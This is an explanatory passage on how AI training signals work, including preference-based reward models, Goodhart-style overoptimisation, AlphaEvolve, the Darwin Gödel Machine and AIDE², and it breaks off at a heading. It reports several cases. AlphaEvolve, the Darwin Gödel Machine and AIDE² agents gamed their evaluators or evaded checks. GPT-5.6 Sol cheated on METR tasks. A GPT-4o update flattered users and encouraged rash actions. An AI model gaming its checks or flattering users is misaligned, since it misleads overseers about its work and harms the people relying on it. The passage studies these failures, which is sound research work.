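People can judge essays, advice and conversation, which no program can mark right or wrong. The signal is external because the standard comes from people, and relative because companies usually ask them only which of two answers is better. But training needs more judgments than people can give, since even a short run can produce 100,000 answers. Engineers therefore train a reward model on a smaller set of human choices and use its scores in place of human judgments, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

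### From choices to a trained model

The method has three steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one.
2. Engineers fit a reward model to many such choices. It gives each answer a score on a Bradley-Terry scale.
3. The model in training, called the policy, writes new answers and learns from the reward model's scores by reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

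Recording a person's judgment as a choice between two answers loses much of the information in it. A person who compares two pieces of dangerous medical advice still has to choose one, and the record looks the same as a choice between two good ones. The record also doesn't show how strong the preference was or the reason for it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) ranks training methods by how much they compress verbal feedback, and puts preference training at the most compressed extreme. For example, a comment that one answer is better because it covers an unusual case becomes a record that this answer won.

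A reward model fitted to comparisons cannot recover how good an answer is in absolute terms, because the Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between scores. A high score means only that an answer beats other answers to the same prompt. The reward model can partly recover how strongly people prefer an answer if many people judge similar pairs. When 90% of them choose the same answer, the fitted gap between the scores is 2.2, and when 60% do, it is 0.4.

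If 60% of comparisons favour a brief answer over a detailed one, it may be because 60% of people always prefer brevity, or because everyone leans slightly towards it and sometimes chooses the other way. The reward model learns the same score gap in both cases. A policy optimised hard enough against that score gives everyone brief answers, including, in the first case, the 40% who always prefer detailed ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, criticises the habit of treating every disagreement as random noise and suggests modelling several sets of preferences instead.

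In the third step, the policy starts writing answers unlike any that people compared. The reward model still scores them, but no human comparison supports those scores.

### Goodhart's law and the curves of 2022

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." With reward models, this effect is called overoptimisation. The policy's score keeps rising while the quality people want levels off or falls.

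Tracking true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, optimised against each proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

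The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This moves the output away from the starting model by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, and the starting model's quality counts as zero, true quality follows

R = d(a − bd).

Here a is the initial rate of improvement, and b determines how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the curve runs as follows:

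| d | Answers to choose from | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 1.2 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to its starting value at d = 5. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, so it about doubles between those two points. In this example, choosing from six answers gives almost two thirds of the possible gain, and nobody could generate enough answers to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning can move the model much further from its starting point. Its quality curve has a slightly different form, d(a − b log d), but it also rises and then falls.

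Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it with up to 60,000. They found that larger proxy reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation. They also found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores two points above average is, on average, one point better in true quality, so selecting for higher scores still raises quality, by half as much as the score. For quality to fall, the errors have to get worse as the policy's answers become less like those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were better in all the comparisons, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers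 higher well after the extra length has stopped helping.

An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount, which does no harm because the ranking stays correct. The problem can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods like direct preference optimisation when GPT-4 judges quality.

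The gold model makes the experiment affordable, but it leaves out the possibility, which Gao and colleagues point out, that people choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Their curves measure the gap between the proxy and its labels, not between the labels and what people would want on reflection.

### Overoptimisation in current models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their theory, the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, so even a policy that used the set perfectly could do no better than pick the best of those. On average, the best of 2M answers is at most

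σ√(2 log 2M)

above the mean. This grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. A second limit, σ√(2K), applies to any policy whose divergence from the starting model is K. Once K exceeds about log 2M, moving further away cannot raise the ceiling, so the useful amount of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the data.

A test of the theory used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Each proxy's best quality grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, a formula with log M fitted almost as well as the predicted one, which uses the square root of log M. The evidence for sharply diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

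Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a recent open model, using reward models fitted to real human choices. One was fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences between replies to patients, the other to readers' preferences between short stories. In both tasks, the reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, while the score on a separate benchmark rose and then fell.

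| Training | Counselling: best score | Counselling: final score | Stories: best score | Stories: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model and penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The policy had learned habits that the reward models scored highly. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, and people who compare two replies at a time don't see that thousands of others begin the same way, so their choices contain little information about repetition. Baldo and colleagues also tried training on whole conversations, with the policy's earlier replies included in the reward model's input, but the benchmark score still declined.

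The penalties in the second row target bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's answers with their scores, looks for such habits, and can add one penalty to a list. Another model checks every new answer against the list and subtracts half a point for each match. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method. However, Kimi K3, which had no part in the training, also gave higher scores to the policy trained with the penalties.

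### Refreshing the reward model during training

If reward models fail on unfamiliar answers, an obvious solution is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, final quality rises by

b × d × log k.

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so the third and fourth rounds together add only as much as the second. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

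*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF on small models, with a gold reward model supplying the comparisons instead of people. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the gains levelled off after three rounds. The most reliable approach was to train each reward model on all the comparisons so far and restart the policy from the original model every round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with better feedback later.

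Baldo and colleagues tried to repair their counselling reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs that targeted the bad habits they had found. Its accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a new policy trained against it exploited it through mostly different habits. This doesn't show that fresh human feedback would fail, because the old reward model and the penalty judge, rather than people, had determined which answer in each new pair counted as better.

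Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind updated the reward model much more often in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They had a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model write answers to 64 prompts at a time, collected one choice between answers for each prompt, and then adjusted both the reward model and the policy. They also estimated the reward model's uncertainty and used it to select which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their policy matched one whose reward model had learned from 200,000 choices between the starting model's answers.

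Earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every reinforcement signal. They extrapolate that their advantage would grow to a thousandfold with a million choices. A larger reward model both simulated the human choices and judged the final policies, so the experiment shows that the method learns a fixed set of preferences efficiently. It doesn't show whether people would like the result.

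Some researchers hope to update the reward model without asking people again. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), for example, improves it using the policy's new answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) casts doubt on loops that rely only on such signals. It cites the URPO system, in which relying on such signals alone often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, and concludes that human preference data is still necessary.

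### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, recognised the problem by the 27th, and began restoring the previous version on the 28th.

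OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT-4o's increased sycophancy to several modifications that had each looked beneficial. One was an added reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the modifications together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first post on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

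A thumbs-up is an absolute rating, but it records only whether the answer pleased someone at that moment. A person about to make a rash decision may give a thumbs-up to encouragement and a thumbs-down to a warning.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the update with those of other users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user data.

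The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it relied on the same kind of immediate reaction that the thumbs data had added to training. If users reward flattery in training, they are likely to reward it in the test too. The testers were more independent because they judged the model's behaviour against the company's written guidelines as well as by their own impressions.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so it is unclear how much of the change that data caused. The case does show that a model can do well with users while getting worse by its maker's own standards.

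### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Pairwise votes also determine the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, converts the votes into Bradley-Terry ratings. A high ranking attracts publicity, so AI companies have a reason to optimise for the votes even if they never train on them directly.

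In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard. The different model that Meta released to the public ranked about 32nd when it joined. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version for human preference.

Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues published a broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They reported that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open models together received about 30%. In an experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%.

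Private testing can raise a rating even if none of the versions is better than the others. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions, and chance errors in their ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. That corresponds to a win rate of only 53% against an equal opponent, but it can move a model up several places where many models have similar ratings. New votes after the release gradually remove this advantage.

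LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and that any company could submit more models. It argued that one company running more tests was not unfair to the others, and that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because the public could not try them. It also objected that the training experiment did not measure the effect on Arena votes, because its benchmark used a language model as the judge.

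The last objection limits what the experiment proves, but it doesn't weaken the concern about unequal access. LMArena can also fairly say that a company that tests 27 versions and keeps the one people like best is responding to real preferences. Whether this makes the model better depends on why people like it, which could be for its accuracy or for its enthusiasm and formatting. The votes alone don't show the reason, although LMArena can estimate and remove the average effect of measurable features such as length.

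### AI feedback under written principles

Instead of making thousands of choices, people can write down what they want and have a model apply it. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the best-known version in *Constitutional AI* (2022):

1. A model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to a written principle, and rewrites it. Training on the rewritten answers produces a less harmful model.
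2. This model writes two answers to each of a new set of prompts.
3. A feedback model reads a principle and both answers, and assigns a probability to each answer being the better one.
4. A reward model learns harmlessness from these probabilities and helpfulness from human choices.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the policy against this reward model.

Unlike a single human choice, a probability can express how strong a preference is. But when the feedback model reasoned before deciding, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and Bai and colleagues had to limit them to between 40% and 60%. Training for too long also led to overoptimisation, with policies becoming too harsh or adding stock phrases of reassurance to most of their answers to harmful prompts.

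The principles are external, since people write them, anyone can read them, and training the policy does not change the text. But a model interprets them. If the feedback model is instructed to prefer the more respectful answer and mistakes flattery for respect, the policy learns to flatter, even though nobody wrote a principle favouring flattery. Tayal and colleagues note that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model it criticises, which is likely if both come from the same original model.

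A frozen feedback model applies the principles the same way throughout training, so researchers can measure its errors once and correct for them. If the policy judges its own answers, as in Meta's self-rewarding loop, training can change how it applies the principles. The standard then depends partly on the model being trained, even though the text of the principles stays the same.

Chen and colleagues describe every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can replace human judgment. When the signal comes from written principles, researchers can test that claim by asking people to apply the same principles to a sample of answers and comparing their verdicts with the system's. Researchers may learn little from the comparison on difficult subjects, because people also interpret rules differently. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly on ratings of a model's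 responses, even though they had practised using a shared scoring guide.

Written rules also reward only what their writers thought to include, so Baldo and colleagues kept a reward model based on human choices. In their system, a language model both writes and applies the penalties, so the only human standard in the reward is the one the reward model learned.

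## Tests, proofs and benchmarks as the signal

A software test also applies a rule that people wrote in advance, but a computer runs it, so no model has to interpret the rule. If a program returns 41 and the right answer is 42, it fails, however confident the model that wrote it was. People still choose what to test, and so decide what counts as an improvement.

### What a passed check guarantees

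The strictest evaluators are proof checkers such as Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Unless the kernel has a bug, it accepts only valid proofs of the stated theorem. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by searching for proofs in Lean. Together with a geometry program, it scored 28 of 42 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a silver-medal score.

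A Lean proof guarantees only the theorem as stated. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean for AlphaProof, and a mistake in translation can produce a different theorem. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 3 − 5 equals 0. One can therefore prove that a − b is never below zero, which is false in ordinary arithmetic.

A test suite guarantees less than a proof, because it covers only a limited number of inputs. A benchmark has a further gap, because its tasks only sample a broader skill, such as fixing software. Mathematicians can't accept such gaps, and Google Research's *AI as a research partner* argues that any AI method for mathematical discovery needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert who certifies the result.

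### Learning from checkable answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports one of the best-known results of training on answers that a program can check. DeepSeek used GRPO to train a model that had previously learned only to predict text. A solution earned a reward if its final answer matched the answer key or its code passed the tests, and a second, minor rule rewarded the correct format. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the majority answer from 64 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%.

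DeepSeek's engineers chose the problems and the rule for grading solutions. They avoided a learned reward model in this training because they had found that the model being trained might exploit it. But their rule scored only the answer and the format, and the resulting model mixed languages and wrote solutions that were hard to read.

The baseline here is the same model before training. The coin-toss experiments on Qwen showed that this kind of comparison doesn't measure how much of the gain depended on rewarding right answers.

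### New ability or more reliable ability

Yang Yue and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that this kind of training mostly makes existing ability more reliable. They compared models before and after training by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts at each problem solved about 9% more of the problems before training than after.

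Yue and colleagues also found that the original models already assigned reasonable probabilities to the trained models' solutions. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve. On this account, training on checkable answers resembles sharpening, except that it favours right answers instead of probable ones.

A high pass@k can come from luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the successful solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning for most of those problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Xumeng Wen and colleagues, 2025) checked the reasoning systematically. It counted an attempt only if the answer was correct and a language model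 judged the reasoning correct too. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent AIME problems even with many attempts, though this result depends on how well the judge detects bad reasoning.

Other researchers have replied that the training in Yue's comparison was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some puzzles, the starting model failed every attempt and the trained model usually succeeded. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and on some mathematics tests the range of problems the model could solve didn't grow.

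Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested the question under more controlled conditions in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, one at a time, and then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model then solved problems that combined more operations than any it had seen in training. Reinforcement learning on single operations did not have this effect, so the training problems had to require combining operations.

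These results can be reconciled. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 64 attempts then includes a correct one about 6% of the time, and when it does, training makes that solution more likely. If the model never solves the problem, no group provides a training signal, and progress has to come from other problems that use the same skills. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue reached a similar conclusion with artificial tasks in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They found that reinforcement learning added real ability only when earlier training had left room for improvement and the problems were just beyond what the model could already do.

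As of 2026, the evidence doesn't support the claim that training on checkable answers can never add ability, but Yue's finding still holds for much ordinary training on mathematics. Most published comparisons use small open models, so they don't settle what happens in the largest systems. The disagreement is also partly about what counts as an improvement, which, as with sharpening, depends on whether the user can check thousands of attempts.

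### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A checkable score can also guide a search that leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes and colleagues at DeepMind, 2023) describes FunSearch, in which a language model writes variations of a short program and a computer runs and scores them. The best programs go back to the model as examples. One target was the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions per dimension, with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496.

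Its successor AlphaEvolve can edit whole files with hundreds of lines of code, where FunSearch evolved one function of up to 20 lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

1. The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores.
2. The system takes earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
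3. Gemini models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. A computer runs the changed program and scores it. Harder tests follow only if the program does well on easier ones.
5. Promising programs enter the database and serve as material for later prompts.

The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Its successes include an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions.

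*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve usually evolved programs that search for a mathematical object, not programs that build one directly. Each search program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow request to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

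The scoring function has to reward partial progress as well as success. In one problem, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. Counting the pairs that touch gives no credit for pairs that almost touch, so Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between cylinders instead, which made the search faster and more successful.

Novikov and colleagues write that people define the "What?" of a task and AlphaEvolve works out the "How?". In practice, people influence the "How?" too. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when a subject expert used it. On one problem about sets of points in a finite plane, it found only weak constructions until they told it that a certain smaller size was possible. It then immediately found much better ones, and eventually found sets of that size.

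Preparing a mathematical problem took up to a few hours on average, probably because many such problems come with an exact definition of a better answer. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

A score can also lead to a proof. For the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks for the smallest set containing a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve was scored on many prime numbers and found a construction that seemed to work for infinitely many primes. Google's Deep Think system proved the formula for the construction's size in three dimensions, and AlphaProof turned the argument into a Lean proof. In four and five dimensions, Georgiev and colleagues had to check Deep Think's proofs by hand. The four-dimensional proof was already too difficult for AlphaProof.

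### Gains that return to the system

Google also uses AlphaEvolve on the computers and software that its own models depend on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), two company announcements, report these gains:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Scheduling in data centres | 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources recovered |
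| A matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| A routine for attention, a central operation in language models | Up to 32.5% faster |
| The Spanner database | 20% less extra data written to storage |

Google's engineers chose these objectives, which are mostly speed and cost. The second row is a feedback loop, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and reduced its training time, but the effect is small. If the routine does 23% more work per second, it takes about 19% less time, so an overall saving of 1% implies that it used about 5% of the training time. Eliminating the routine entirely would therefore have saved only about 5%. Further gains have to come from other parts of the process, and they make Gemini more capable only if Google uses the saved time for better training.

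Google reported all these figures itself. The method also works only where a program can do the scoring, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require experiments by hand. They allow a language model to grade qualities such as simplicity, but this adds the model's errors to an otherwise exact score.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A program can also apply this kind of search to its own code. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites itself only after proving that the change will raise its expected success. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues note in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) that such proofs are generally impractical, so later systems test each change instead.

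The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, keeps an archive of coding agents. The system picks an agent, which reads its own code and the records of its failures, then rewrites itself. If the new version works, the system tests it on coding tasks and adds it to the archive. Agents with low scores can stay, because their descendants sometimes turn out best. The system changes only the code around the language model, called the harness, and leaves the model's weights fixed.

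*AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese review of self-improvement research, reports that the score on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When the agent that wrote the changes stayed fixed, the SWE-bench score reached only 39.0%. So about 19 of the 30 points didn't require that agent to improve, and the other 11 are evidence that improving it led to better changes.

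That evidence is only suggestive, because one pair of results does not show how much such runs vary by chance. Selecting agents by the same benchmark that supplies the final score also favours agents that scored well by chance. Zhang and colleagues chose coding benchmarks as the objective because rewriting an agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that scores better should also be better at improving itself, though the benchmarks measure that ability only indirectly.

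### AIDE² and its limits

AIDE², from the company Weco, aims more directly at research. Srikanth and colleagues built it from two loops:

1. An inner agent tries to improve code on tasks in machine learning, combinatorial problems and agent design. It sees a public score and has a fixed budget in dollars for each task.
2. When the budget runs out, the agent submits one solution, which receives a private score on data the agent never saw.
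3. An outer agent reads earlier versions of the inner agent with their average private scores, and rewrites the best one.
4. The rewrite becomes the new standard only if its average private score is higher.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. Because the budget was fixed, higher scores came from better use of the money.

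As with private testing on Chatbot Arena, the highest score partly reflects luck. If 100 agents were equally good, the top score would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection. The ranges show one standard error.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent at step 47 | Final agent | Weco's own agent |
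|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, programming contests | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning contests | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench, research code | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2, forecasting | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent clearly improved on the starting agent in the first three tests and probably in the fourth, where the starting agent's three runs varied widely. It clearly beat Weco's own agent only in the programming contests. Weco's agent was a weak opponent there, since it did no better than the starting agent, a pared-down version of an older system. The gains from step 47 to the end carried over only to the programming contests.

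Some of the improvement came from correcting an obvious weakness in the starting agent, which put its whole history into every prompt. The final agent used short summaries instead, which made a typical prompt 7 to 50 times smaller and left more of the budget for further attempts. It also divided its effort among several strategies instead of always refining the best solution so far.

Another change affected the evaluation itself. One task's private scoring program crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the agent's new code prevented the crash. Srikanth and colleagues call this a repair rather than an exploit, which is fair. But it means an agent's code could affect how the system scored its work, and some of the rise in the average may come from the repaired scoring.

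The name "recursive self-improvement" also needs qualifying, because Weco's own agent did all the rewriting in the eight-day run and the improved agents never took over that job. Srikanth and colleagues tested such a handover separately, with three 50-step runs for each agent in that role. The improved agent ended at an average of 0.780 and Weco's agent at 0.782. The improved agent seemed to reach that level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, Weco claims only the first level on its own scale, at which self-improvement is more effective than human development, and not the second, at which the improved agent is also a better improver.

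Weco's staff chose the tasks, scores and budgets for AIDE², so it fits what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator. All the other systems in this section also fit that description.

### When wrong answers pass

Imperfect tests do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts are right and all of these pass, but 2% of the wrong ones pass too. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 right ones and 198 wrong ones pass, so only about a third of the passing attempts are right. With the same test, the result depends heavily on how often the model succeeds:

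| Attempts that are right | Passing attempts that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

The same test that works well on easy problems can therefore mostly reward mistakes on hard ones. If only 1% of attempts are right, the test must let through no more than about one in 900 wrong attempts for 90% of the passing attempts to be right.

As with self-grading, training on the passing attempts reinforces the wrong answers that passed as well as the right ones. Searching through many attempts for one that passes is no safer. If a model can't solve a problem and each wrong attempt has an independent 2% chance of passing, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will pass.

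### Reward hacking and hidden tests

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing the intended task. It requires no intent to deceive, because selection favours whatever scores well. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited such flaws. Some of the flaws arose because the evaluator checked a condition only at separate points, although the condition had to hold everywhere. The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes evaded a check for invented information instead of inventing less. AIDE²'s agents reported speed gains that disappeared in real use.

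Srikanth and colleagues measured the last problem on a kind of task that the AIDE² run had not included. Agents wrote faster versions of low-level routines and saw only how fast each routine ran by itself. The researchers then put the routines into complete training programs to see how much of the speedup remained. They counted reward hacking in 21 of 38 cases (55%) for the starting agent, 12 (32%) for the final one and 15 (39%) for Weco's own agent. The fall from 21 to 12 is probably real, but the three-case difference between the final agent and Weco's could easily be chance.

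Reward hacking declined even though the selection never measured it directly. Selecting on private scores may have removed some agents that relied on flaws in the public scores. The final agent's prompts also included a reminder that hidden data would determine the score and that it should prefer robust solutions. Srikanth and colleagues did not determine which change caused the decline.

Developers mainly guard against cheating by hiding the tests that determine which version survives, as AIDE² does. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 judges this more effective than telling a model not to cheat. Hidden tests catch tricks that fit only the visible tests, but not tricks that exploit a flaw in both sets. Each selection based on the hidden scores also leaks a little information about those tests, so developers need fresh tests for the final assessment. Fixed budgets prevent a system from raising its score by using more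 computation, and more exact evaluators can remove some loopholes.

### Benchmarks that wear out

A benchmark can also stop distinguishing good systems from better ones. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) reports that self-improving agents slow down or stall once they have learned everything a fixed evaluator can distinguish. *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), also from Cambridge, claims that an agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it".

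Selecting agents by test score directly targets only the abilities the test measures, but other abilities may improve or get worse as scores rise. AIDE²'s agents, for example, improved at weather forecasting, which none of their selection tasks covered. If every candidate gets full marks, the test gives no basis for choosing between them.

One response is to change the evaluator as the agents improve, and Srikanth and colleagues cite work that evolves the two together. This keeps the test difficult but brings back the coevolution problem that a steady or rising score no longer shows progress on a fixed scale.

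Errors in a benchmark matter most when scores are near the maximum. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that people had screened for quality. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from the set that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

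The two faults make each other worse. A model that writes its own correct solution can fail a faulty test, while one that remembers the original solution passes. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect memory instead of skill. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% is less likely to reflect memory, because the same language model powered the agents before and after. A replacement benchmark can also have faults. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, in 2026 as well.

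Reward hacking can distort the measurement of progress even when the tests are sound. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

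Counting cheating as success instead of failure raises the estimate more than twentyfold, from about a day and a half of working time to nearly seven weeks. METR doesn't consider the estimates robust, and it had warned a month earlier that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The two higher estimates are well above that limit.

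## AI research as the loop, and who judges its results

In the systems of the previous section, people supplied the evaluator and the system had no authority to revise it. In AI research, a model that helps build its successor can write training code and run experiments, but it can also write the tests and train the reward models used to choose which version of the successor to keep. In his argument for an intelligence explosion, I. J. Good took for granted that the machine could recognise a better design, but here the machine may also change the criteria for judging designs.

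The central distinction in Chen and colleagues' survey is between bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also modifies the criteria or mechanism of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed study the bounded kind, usually with an automatic signal and people who audit the outcomes. They found few systems that validate and apply their own changes without human review, and they consider such a system most consequential when it also rewrites its own definition of "better".

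### The Gödel machine

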